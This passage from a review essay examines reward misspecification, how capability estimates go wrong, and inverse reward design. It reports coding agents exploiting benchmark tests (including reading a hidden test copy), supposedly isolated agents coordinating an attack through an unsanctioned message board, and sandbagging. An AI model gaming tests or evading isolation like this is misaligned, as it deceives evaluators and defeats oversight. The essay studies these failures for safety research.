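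A repair can also rest on a false belief about what the agent can reach. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding task whose maintainers had blocked one route to a protected test. The repair looked complete because the recorded exploit no longer worked, but one of seven fresh attempts read a second copy of the test elsewhere in the environment. Separating agents from each other can fail in the same way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had coordinated the attack on Hugging Face through an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary.

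### A theorem about perfect optimisation

These experiments compare agents of limited ability. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Marklund and colleagues, considers an agent that knows its environment completely and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. A consequentialist reward depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

The theorem compares the agent with two baselines. The first, V₀, is the best average true reward available from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, falls over and does neither good nor harm. The second, V̄, is the average true reward when a fully capable agent maximises a reward function chosen without that information. The paper argues that V̄ is much lower, because a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might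 rearrange the world to suit that goal. A catastrophe is an average true reward below a threshold V† between the two baselines.

The theorem says that an agent can stay at or above V† only if

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

The left side is the number of bits of information that the proxy r̂ carries about the true reward r\*. On the right, σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the second baseline. D is a standard measure of how different two probabilities are, and it grows as V̄ + σ̄/2 approaches zero. Each outcome has some chance of happening if a capable agent tries to bring it about, and p is the highest such chance for any outcome after averaging over possible environments.

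Besides assuming that rewards depend only on outcomes, the theorem needs three conditions:

- Given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment.
- The true reward is independent of what the agent is able to bring about.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so knowing that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other.

Suppose V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, so D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy must carry at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is not much data. The paper's conclusion that a safe proxy needs a prohibitive amount of information depends on much larger estimates as well as on the theorem. The paper suggests that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to describe millions or billions of them.

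The factor 1/p is the part relevant to false beliefs. The designer does not know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so the proxy has to identify good outcomes for many different environments. In the paper's simple example, outcomes fall into equally likely groups and the agent can reach only one group. With 1,000 groups and the figures above, the proxy must carry at least 2,300 bits.

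If the designer knows which group the agent can reach, the minimum falls to 2.3 bits, because the proxy needs to describe only that group. (The paper doesn't consider this case, but the same arithmetic applies.) Accurate beliefs about the agent can therefore replace a great deal of information about values. But if the designer is certain of the wrong group, they may write an excellent description of outcomes the agent can't reach, and the agent then does no better than it would with an arbitrary goal.

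The third condition is the least realistic, because people's preferences generalise. Someone who dislikes one flooded house will dislike another. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes within a group have the same value, but different groups remain independent. Here p refers to reaching any outcome in a group, which may be much easier than reaching a particular one. They argue that p stays small if all outcomes in a group are attainable in the same environments. But if an agent could reach a group by different routes in most environments, p would be close to 1 and the first factor would add almost nothing.

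A further theorem covers an agent with limited capability, which balances the proxy against staying close to the uninformed policies of the first baseline. A number λ sets how hard it pursues the proxy. However little information the designer can supply, the agent does better than V₀ for some proxy and some positive λ. The only condition is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. This result is called Goldilocks' Law, because too little optimisation gains nothing and too much leads to catastrophe. The proof shows that a suitable λ exists but not how to find it, so a designer who misjudges the agent's strength can still set λ too high.

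### Newer models that exploit less

The theorem describes an agent that always maximises its proxy. Language models do not always do so, and the best recent evidence shows exploitation rising and then falling. Luo and colleagues audited passing attempts on several sets of tasks, counting an exploit only when the record showed that the agent had deliberately gained credit by improper means. On the original SWE-bench Pro, they calculated the share of tasks with at least one such attempt, using tasks that all the models in a comparison had passed:

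| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The rise fits Pan's results. Fable 5 exploited 25 tasks that the older Opus 4.7 did not, while Opus 4.7 exploited one that Fable 5 did not. The newer models were exploiting weaknesses that had made no difference before.

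The fall is harder to explain. Only a small part of it arises because a model that stops exploiting a task may fail it, which removes the task from the comparison. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed, Fable 5's rate was still 66.7%. Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to the network and to repository history. A change in access may therefore have contributed to the drop, and they decline to attribute it to better alignment. On another set of tasks, Fable 5.1 exploited slightly more often than Fable 5, at 3.0% against 1.5%.

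Thaman's results also show that capability and exploitation can vary separately on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate, 88.5%, and no exploits on the standard versions. OpenAI's o3 succeeded almost as often, at 87.9%, but exploited in 11.8% of runs. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and initial training, yet V3 exploited in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%. V3's later training relied mainly on worked examples, and R1-Zero's mainly on reinforcement learning. The comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning from everything else that changed, but it shows that models with a common origin can respond very differently to the same reward.

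In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend from Pan's. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests of individual features and hidden tests that combined those features. The visible tests rest on the assumption that features that work separately will also work together. All the models did well on the visible tests, but stronger models' scores dropped less on the hidden ones. No model closed the gap completely, and more attempts to refine the programs did not reliably reduce it.

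Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad. Some of the gap may come from an agent memorising the visible tests, and some from an agent honestly trying to build a database but failing to make the parts work together. Greater skill reduces the second kind of failure, so the gap can shrink even if the agent is just as willing to exploit the tests. Pan's traffic agents stopped on the ramp because that policy scored better under the proxy, not because they lacked skill.

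A stronger agent is better at finding faults in a reward, but it is also better at doing the task honestly, and its training affects which it does. A designer who sees no exploits from a capable model may therefore be right to trust it on that task, but the model may start exploiting the same kind of reward when the task is harder. On Thaman's harder tasks, even Claude Opus 4.5 began to use exploits, in 1.2% of runs.

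## Why estimates of an agent's ability come out wrong

A designer can misjudge an agent even after testing it. Designers usually judge an agent's ability from their own trials, experience with earlier systems, and benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing systems. Any of these can lead them to overestimate or underestimate the agent, but the measured errors for current language models are mostly underestimates.

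Published results are often about old models. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, compared the language models tested in 12,668 papers with the best model publicly available at the time of each test. The median paper was 10.45 points behind on a capability index that puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 only 7.9 points apart. Most papers don't give the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. In the 746 papers that give it, the median gap was 3.52 points. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general, so a designer could easily take a finding about an old model as a fact about a new one. The study does not show how many findings would change with a better model.

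### What a failed test shows

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does well on a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it would do well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the skill. For a translation task, the prompt may ask the model to act as a professional translator, but it may not include a dictionary.

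An agent's ability is its highest success rate p(e) over all the set-ups e it might run in. Apart from luck and cheating, a test under one set-up can't measure more than that maximum, so its result is a lower bound. An honest success therefore proves that the agent has the ability, but an agent can fail a test and still have it. Capability elicitation means finding better set-ups to raise the bound.

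Chance makes a failed test even weaker evidence that an agent can't do something. Suppose the delivery robot opens the laboratory door on 1% of its attempts. In a test of ten pushes, all ten will fail about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), but over 1,000 deliveries with one push each, the robot is almost certain to open the door at least once. A robot that learns may then work out what it did differently.

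### What the test set-up leaves out

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that improve a finished model, such as better prompts, tools, and ways of choosing among several answers. To compare the techniques, the team estimated how much more training compute would have given the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C does as well with a technique as a model trained with compute C′ does without it, the gain is C′/C.

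One example is Toolformer, a small model that its developers fine-tuned (trained further) to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. On benchmarks of factual knowledge and maths, it beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the fine-tuning was worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute on those benchmarks. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt was worth more than a 26-fold increase on one language benchmark. Davidson and colleagues, who reviewed these and other techniques using other researchers' results, found that most were worth more than a 5-fold increase and that fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They had little confidence in any single figure, and the gains were often confined to one kind of task. Even so, a designer who tests a model without such improvements may be testing something much weaker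 than the agent that will eventually run.

More recent experiments measure this difference directly. A scaffold is the software that organises a model's steps and connects it to tools. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold alternated between reasoning and acting, one wrote a complete plan first, and one split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, the best and worst scaffolds were 28 percentage points apart when Starace excluded runs that hit a software bug, and 14 points apart when those runs counted as failures.

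On the harder questions, Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds than Anthropic's two smaller models did, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The simplest scaffold also had a different set of tools, so the comparison can't separate the tools' effect from the scaffold's. This matters less to a designer, because the agent will run with some combination of scaffold and tools, and testing it with a different combination can be misleading whichever of the two is responsible.

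A test also limits how long a model can work and how often it can answer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) relaxed both limits for six models by raising the budget of tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and allowing up to 999 answers per attempt. The gains below are in percentage points, except HealthBench's gain from the larger budget, which is in its own scoring points.

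| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
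| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two gains overlap, so they can't be added together, and the FrontierMath results come from only 12 problems. The table still shows that no single adjustment removes the shortfall. Nearly doubling the budget on SWE-Bench Pro barely changed the score, while letting the model answer again added 14.4 points.

Answering repeatedly raised a model's score on Humanity's Last Exam by 9.3 points without feedback and by 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct. An agent in reinforcement learning similarly makes many attempts and receives a score for each. A designer who judges the agent by a single attempt without feedback tests it under worse conditions than it will have in training.

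The shortfall can also grow from one model to the next. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets, while the newer ones generally kept improving. A budget large enough to show what an old agent could do may therefore be too small for its successor.

### The same model at 70% and 100%

The clearest current example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple games in which the agent has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

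| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The difference lies mainly in memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the standard set-up lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Extra reasoning did not make up for the lost memory. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted set-up with its reasoning switched off, against 62.7% on the standard one with reasoning at its maximum. A designer who turned the reasoning up but kept the standard set-up would still have underestimated the model by more than 30 points.

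Comparing scores from different set-ups causes another error. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported the 99.9% score, and news coverage widely compared it with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin notes that the 7.8% came from the standard set-up. The new model scored 62.7% on that set-up, which is still a large rise, but the news comparison also credited the model with the effect of the new software.

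A model's score depends on the set-up in which it is tested, so a designer needs the score for the set-up in which the agent will run. That set-up can change after the designer has written the reward. For example, if an engineer later gives the agent a better memory, the agent's abilities grow even though the model is the same.

### Skills that only training brings out

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, unlike prompts, tools and larger budgets, and it can bring out skills that prompts miss. Such skills are hard to study because nobody knows where to look for them, so Greenblatt and colleagues created some. They trained models to solve problems well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password.

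Training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks that required long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Training on examples from a weaker model did not recover all the performance the password unlocked, regardless of the number of examples, so the method is less reliable when a model's hidden skill exceeds that of whoever writes the examples.

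The team also tried reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This recovered most of the locked model's coding skill. It did worse on maths, where the locked model imitated such a weak model that it seldom produced a correct solution for the reward to reinforce.

Training an agent on a reward is a strong form of elicitation, and it happens after the designer has written the reward. Training may then bring out a skill that prompting did not, provided the agent shows some trace of it by chance.

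A model may also perform below its ability even when nobody designed it to. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. They also discuss sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The password lock is only a rough stand-in for either case, because naturally hidden skills may depend on context in more complicated ways and be harder to recover.

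### Forecasts for agents that don't exist yet

A reward often outlasts the agent it was written for, so the designer also needs to forecast what later agents will be able to do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters (the people with the best record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

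Todd's forecasts were higher than most but still too low. In August 2025 he expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September of that year. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. Todd says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

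Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He assumed that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would slow partway back to the old trend, and he misread low scores. Benchmark scores tend to follow a curve on which a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A designer who sees an agent's success rate at opening doors go from 2% to 4% may expect 6% from the next version, but the same amount of progress would take it to 8%.

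Some forecasts have instead overestimated progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very fast progress and found that measured progress was about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%. None of these forecasters was writing a reward, and most of the predictions were about benchmark scores or revenue. The errors show that ability is hard to predict in general, but not how often designers misjudge whether an agent can take a particular action.

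### Estimates that come out too high

If a benchmark's questions get into a model's training data, the model can score well by remembering the answers. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit of 255 studies that found researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to ChatGPT's models within a year. Contamination was therefore possible on a large scale, though exposure alone doesn't show that scores rose. Agents also score higher than their skill justifies when they find an answer key or a copy of the hidden tests. A designer who trusts such a score overestimates the agent's skill at the task and underestimates its ability to score well without doing the task.

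Asking the model what it can do can also produce an overestimate. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models saw 490 maths questions and chose, before solving any, whether to answer each one or pass it on. They chose to answer more than they could solve.

A skill shown on a test may also fail outside it. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, praised the model's result on ARC-AGI-3 but suspected that it would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. This was a launch-day guess, made without measurements. McFadyen and colleagues provide firmer evidence of a related problem. Their main results count an attempt as a success if any of its answers was correct. When they counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, and on HealthBench models often reached a good answer and then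 replaced it with a worse one.

Counting any success is appropriate when the designer wants to know whether an agent could ever do something forbidden. It is too generous when the reward depends on the agent doing something reliably. Take the robot that must deliver a parcel upstairs, and suppose that it can now climb, but not every time. A successful trip takes eight steps and returns 10 − 8 = 2. If the robot falls, it lies on the stairs until the episode ends, for a return of −20. Driving off the loading dock still returns −1. With a probability p of climbing successfully, the stairs are the better choice only if

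2p − 20(1 − p) > −1

which requires p to be above about 0.86. A designer who watches the robot climb the stairs in eight trials out of ten may reasonably conclude that it can climb stairs, but at that success rate the reward still favours the dock.

### From the door test to the missing penalty

A wrong estimate does harm when it changes the reward. Suppose the designer of the original delivery robot thinks there is a 10% chance that it can open the laboratory door, and plans a penalty of 5 for entering the laboratory. They test the robot to check, but leave its motor on a weak setting. The door needs a push of 40 newtons, so it stays shut when the robot pushes with 25. On the normal setting, the robot would push with 60.

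The designer believes that a robot able to open the door would fail such a test only 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it can open the door falls to

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.006

But on the weak setting the robot would have failed the test whether or not it could open the door at normal power, so the correct probability is still 10%. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) states the general rule that evidence equally likely in two possible worlds doesn't change the odds between them.

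At 0.6%, the designer treats the door as locked and drops the penalty. The robot then makes its deliveries at normal power and goes through the laboratory. The designer would have done better not to test the robot, because they would have kept the penalty.

There is very little direct evidence that real designers use test results to write rewards in this way. The elicitation experiments above measured what models could do, but did not study how designers used the results. The survey by Booth and colleagues shows that most practitioners adjust rewards after watching an agent train, so what they observe likely has some influence on the rewards. However, the survey did not record what they believed about the agent's abilities. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes developers using test failures to choose training data, which makes it plausible that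 test results shape rewards too. Still, the step from a wrong estimate to a wrong reward remains mostly an inference from examples like the door.

### Questions that nobody asked

Better elicitation would have corrected the door test. The designer could have run the motor at full power, allowed hundreds of attempts and rewarded the robot for opening the door. If it succeeded, they would have known that the reward needed a penalty. If it still failed, they could have kept the penalty as a precaution. Davidson and colleagues suggest this approach for dangerous abilities, with a safety margin and protections in place before a model shows the ability.

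All of this assumes that the designer thought of the door. A robot that can't push it open might follow a cleaner through it, and repeated test pushes wouldn't reveal that. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 answers to each question, but these could show only the skills that the questions required. The team that disabled the robot arm's gripper had no reason to test whether a blow could force the fingers apart, because they thought they had ruled out grasping.

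*LLM Capability Limits* describes the difference between elicitation and adaptive evaluation in geometric terms. Each benchmark measures how far a model's abilities extend in one direction. Elicitation extends the known region in directions that someone has already chosen to measure. Adaptive evaluation adds new directions by using earlier results to design new tests. It may therefore reveal the open door behind the cleaner, but somebody still has to recognise that the designer would object to the robot using it.

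Reading the full record of a test may also reveal something the designer never thought to ask about. According to *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), records of models' work contain information about ability even on benchmarks where scores have reached their ceiling. In some domains this information lies in the model's reasoning and tool use. The study used the records to judge how capable models were, which is easier than spotting one unexpected action. A designer who watched a recording of the door test might notice the robot turn to follow a passing cleaner, which a result marked only "door stayed shut" would not show.

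## Inverse reward design

Tests cannot cover every action that a designer failed to imagine, so some methods have the agent correct for the omissions instead. In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, the agent treats the proxy reward as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than as the definition of it. Alice wrote her robot's reward expecting it to encounter only grass and dirt. A penalty for lava would not have changed the robot's behaviour anywhere she expected it to go, so its absence is not evidence of how she feels about lava. An agent that accounts for this will not assume that she approves of crossing it.

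People interpret language in a similar way. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. But what a speaker leaves out is informative only if they had a reason to say it, just as a missing penalty is informative only if the designer had a reason to include it.

### From the proxy to the true reward

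A designer starts from the true reward and picks a proxy. In inverse reward design, the agent infers the true reward from the designer's choice of proxy, treating the designer's models of the agent and its world as known.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write a reward as a list of weights, one for each feature of a route. For the delivery robot, the features could be arriving, taking a step and entering the laboratory, with weights of 10, −1 and −p. The method's central assumption is that designers tend to choose proxies that lead to behaviour with a high true reward:

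P(proxy | w\*, M) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here w\* is the true reward, M is the world the designer has in mind, and V is the expected true reward of the behaviour the proxy produces in M. β measures how well the designer chooses a proxy. At β = 0 they pick at random, and at a very high β they almost always pick one of the best. V also depends on how the designer thinks an agent responds to a proxy. The paper assumes the designer expects nearly optimal behaviour, with better routes exponentially more likely.

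The agent starts with a prior probability for each candidate w\*. It multiplies each prior by the probability that a designer with that true reward would have written the observed proxy, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

The difficulty is in the sign ∝. To get an actual probability, the agent has to divide exp(β × V) by the sum of the same expression over every proxy the designer could have written. It can't skip this normaliser, because its size depends on w\*. A candidate that adds 100 points to every route, for example, would seem to explain the observed proxy extremely well, but it would explain every other proxy equally well, and the division removes the advantage. Calculating the sum exactly is usually impossible, since there may be infinitely many proxies and each one requires the agent to solve a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations:

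- Sampling proxies. The agent draws a limited number of proxies, plans with each and adds up the results. The team found that it helped to include the candidate w\* itself among them.
- Summing over routes. The agent adds up the exponentiated true reward of every possible route in M and raises the total to the power β. This amounts to pretending that the designer gave β demonstrations of the behaviour the proxy produces in M. The agent then applies inverse reinforcement learning, a standard way of inferring a reward from demonstrations.

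In the second approximation, the agent ignores the numbers in the designer's proxy except for the behaviour they lead to in M.

### Planning with an uncertain reward

After the inference, the agent has a probability for each candidate reward and still has to choose a route. Maximising the expected reward would mean optimising the average of the candidates, regardless of how much they differ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the agent draw a sample of candidates and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across that sample.

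The agent can look for the worst case over the whole route or separately at each step. The step-by-step version is more cautious, because a different candidate can supply the worst value each time, and it was also much more robust in a preliminary comparison. The team thinks this is probably because the whole-route version needs one sampled candidate that captures the worst case for every terrain at once. In the step-by-step version, one candidate that penalizes lava is enough to keep the robot out of it.

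Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If the features are scaled so that one of two actions scores zero under every candidate reward function, the agent will take that action unless the other scores above zero under all of them. Setting the starting position's score to zero instead tends to make an unsure agent stay where it is. Setting the score of the average behaviour in the training world to zero worked best, and it makes an unsure agent fall back on something like that behaviour. The team thinks this worked because its training and test maps were similar.

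### Lavaland

The test environment, Lavaland, is a grid based on Alice's problem. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The measure was the share of runs in which the robot entered lava, compared with a robot that took the proxy literally. There were four versions:

| Version | What the robot observes | Why the proxy is unreliable on lava |
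|---|---|---|
| Side effect | An indicator for each terrain, including lava | No training run depended on the weight for lava |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors that always agree in training | One sensor reads lava as grass and the other as the target |
| Hidden terrain, raw data | 50 numbers that vary with the terrain | The designer fitted a formula to 1,000 samples, none of them lava |
| Hidden terrain, classifier | A classifier's guess at the terrain | The classifier has to call lava grass, dirt or target |

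In the versions with indicators, inverse reward design reliably avoided the problem. The results with raw data were similar, even though nobody had given the robot a concept of lava. The classifier version was much harder for every method, because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target.

No human designer took part in the Lavaland experiments. The team drew the proxies at random in the first two versions and fixed the terrain values in the other two (+1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass). One conference reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted to see a real problem with a reward written by a person. The robot also had the training map, so it knew exactly which world its imaginary designer had in mind. The experiments therefore show what an agent can do with an accurate account of the designer's beliefs, but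 not how it would get that account.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list several limits of their method. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid "a giant pot of gold", and they expect it will be better to use the inference to ask the designer follow-up questions. The method requires repeated planning, which is slow in complex environments. It also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward, but a weighted sum of features may be unable to express that reward. If the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no set of weights would capture what Alice wants. The model of the designer also allows for random errors but not systematic ones.

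### The delivery robot and the locked door

The delivery robot shows how much depends on M. Suppose the robot starts by believing that the laboratory penalty p is equally likely to be 0, 5 or 10. The designer could have written either the original reward, which has no penalty, or one with a penalty big enough to keep the robot out, and wrote the original. Let β be 1.

First, let M be the world the designer believes in, where the door is locked. Both proxies then send the robot along the corridor, for a true return of 4 whatever the value of p. The designer was equally likely to write either proxy, so the choice gives the robot no information and the three probabilities stay at one third. The robot knows that the door opens, but with a mean penalty of 5 it values the laboratory route at 8 − 5 = 3, so it takes the corridor for 4.

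Now let M be the real world. The original reward sends the robot through the laboratory, for a true return of 8 − p, while the other proxy still gives 4. The probability that the designer would write the original reward is

e^(8−p) / (e^(8−p) + e⁴)

This is 0.98 if p is 0, 0.27 if p is 5 and 0.002 if p is 10. After rescaling, the three values of p have probabilities of about 0.78, 0.21 and 0.002, and the mean penalty is about 1.1. The laboratory route is now worth 6.9, compared with 4 for the alternative, so the robot enters the laboratory. It has reasonably inferred that a designer who knew about the door and cared about the laboratory would probably have added a penalty, but this designer did not know about the door.

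Inverse reward design therefore handles a belief error only if the agent has the designer's false model. This includes the designer's beliefs about the agent's skill, as the second row below shows:

| What the robot thinks the designer believed | Probability that p is 0, 5, 10 | Mean penalty | Value of the laboratory route | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The door is locked | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 5.0 | 3.0 | Corridor |
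| The door opens, but the robot will never try it | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 5.0 | 3.0 | Corridor |
| There is a 10% chance that the door opens | 0.42, 0.33, 0.25 | 4.1 | 3.9 | Corridor |
| There is a 20% chance that the door opens | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 | 3.3 | 4.7 | Laboratory |
| The door opens and the robot will take the best route | 0.78, 0.21, 0.002 | 1.1 | 6.9 | Laboratory |

The paper's own model of the agent can't represent the second row, because it always makes the better route more likely.

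Even with the right model, the inference only stops the robot from drawing a false conclusion. When the designer thinks the door is locked, the proxy carries no information about the laboratory, so the robot has to rely on its prior. If the candidate penalties had been 0, 2 and 4, the mean penalty would have been 2 and the robot would have gone in. A reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what to do about the prior, which in this example determines whether the robot goes in.

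Worst-case planning makes the robot less dependent on the average. With candidate penalties of 0, 5 and 10, it avoids the laboratory, which is worth −2 in the worst case. It can even compensate for a wrong M. If the robot uses the real world as M and draws 20 candidates, there is a 99% chance that at least one has a penalty of 5 or more, which is enough to keep it in the corridor. But this works only because β = 1 describes a rather careless designer. Misjudging what the designer knew does more harm when the robot assumes a more skilled designer. At β = 10, the probability that a candidate has a penalty of 5 or more falls to about 0.00005, so 20 draws will almost certainly include no such candidate.

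The method helps less with the opposite mistake, where the designer wrongly thinks the robot can climb stairs. A robot with the designer's model would expect to climb them, so it would see that the designer had no reason to mention the loading dock. With a suitable prior, it would then avoid driving off the edge, but it still could not deliver the parcel.

### Where the designer's model comes from

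In the formal definition, M is the world in which the designer believes the agent will run. In Lavaland, M is the training map. The believed world and the training environment are the same for Alice, but they can differ. Suppose the delivery designer tests the reward in the real building with a weak robot that never gets the door open. In a record of the training environment, the door can be opened, but the designer still believes it is locked. A later, stronger robot that uses this record as M will infer that the designer doesn't mind it opening the door.

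If the designer had watched a strong robot cross the laboratory and still kept the reward, that inference would have been right. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) justify the method by arguing that designers work by trial and error, so the final reward probably produces good behaviour in the environments they used. This justification fits the many practitioners in Booth and colleagues' survey who adjusted their rewards after watching an agent train, but it covers only behaviour that the agent showed during training.

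The designer could also supply M directly by writing down what they think the agent can do. They wouldn't need to know which of these beliefs were false, since the agent could compare them with its own model. Another option is to infer the beliefs from behaviour. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) tested this with simulated users who gave demonstrations in a grid world while misunderstanding what the controls did. Standard inverse reinforcement learning could not recover their reward, but it succeeded once an algorithm had learned what the users thought the controls did and added this to the model of the user.

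The same problem affects rewards learned from people's choices between stretches of behaviour. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) shows mathematically that if people's choices rest on false beliefs about the environment, an agent that assumes those beliefs are true can learn a reward that mixes up their goals and their beliefs. West, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who ran a randomised trial with 211 people in a grid world, point out that researchers had largely assumed, rather than tested, that false beliefs affect feedback this way.

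The inferred reward depends on how accurately the designer is modelled. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a tiny error in the model of a person's behaviour can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, though, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. This is encouraging for efforts to improve such models, but a small error in the reward can still change what the agent does. In the table above, raising the designer's supposed doubt about the lock from 10% to 20% lowers the mean penalty by only 0.8, but that is enough to make the robot enter the laboratory.

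### Does Theorem 1 rule the method out?

Mechergui and Sreedharan say that inverse reward design fails when the designer has false beliefs about what the agent can do. They take the method to be a search for one reward that suits both the world the designer believes in and the actual world, and such a reward may not exist. But the method works on their own two-switch example, where the designer wrongly believes that the left switch leads to the safe state.

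Suppose the designer can reward the agent for pressing left or for pressing right, and chooses left. The agent considers two possible true rewards, one worth 1 in the safe state and 0 in the unsafe state, and the other the reverse. In the designer's model, pressing left leads to safety. With β = 1, a designer who wants safety therefore rewards left with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73, and a designer who wants the unsafe state does so with probability 0.27. If the agent initially considered both true rewards equally likely, it is now 73% sure that the designer wants safety. It knows how the switches are really wired, so it presses right and reaches the safe state. If it instead uses the real wiring as M when interpreting the designer's choice, it becomes 73% sure that the designer wants the unsafe state and presses left.

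The inferred reward only has to rank the outcomes as the designer does, so it need not produce the same action in both worlds. Mechergui and Sreedharan accept that recovering the designer's reward is enough when it leads to the same occupancy frequencies in both models, but say this is not a general solution. Their experimental comparison can't settle the question because it used a modified version of the method that skipped the inference.

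Their objection does hold when no reward can express what the designer wants. The patrol robot's designer wants the server room and the archive each to have some chance of a visit. They believe button 2 is equally likely to lead to either room, so they give the server room a higher reward to make the robot press it. A robot that knows the designer's model infers that the server room is better. But button 2 always leads to the server room, so the robot presses it every night and never visits the archive. Knowing the designer's false model doesn't help, because every candidate reward either ranks one room above the other or values them equally.

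### Learning from more than one reward

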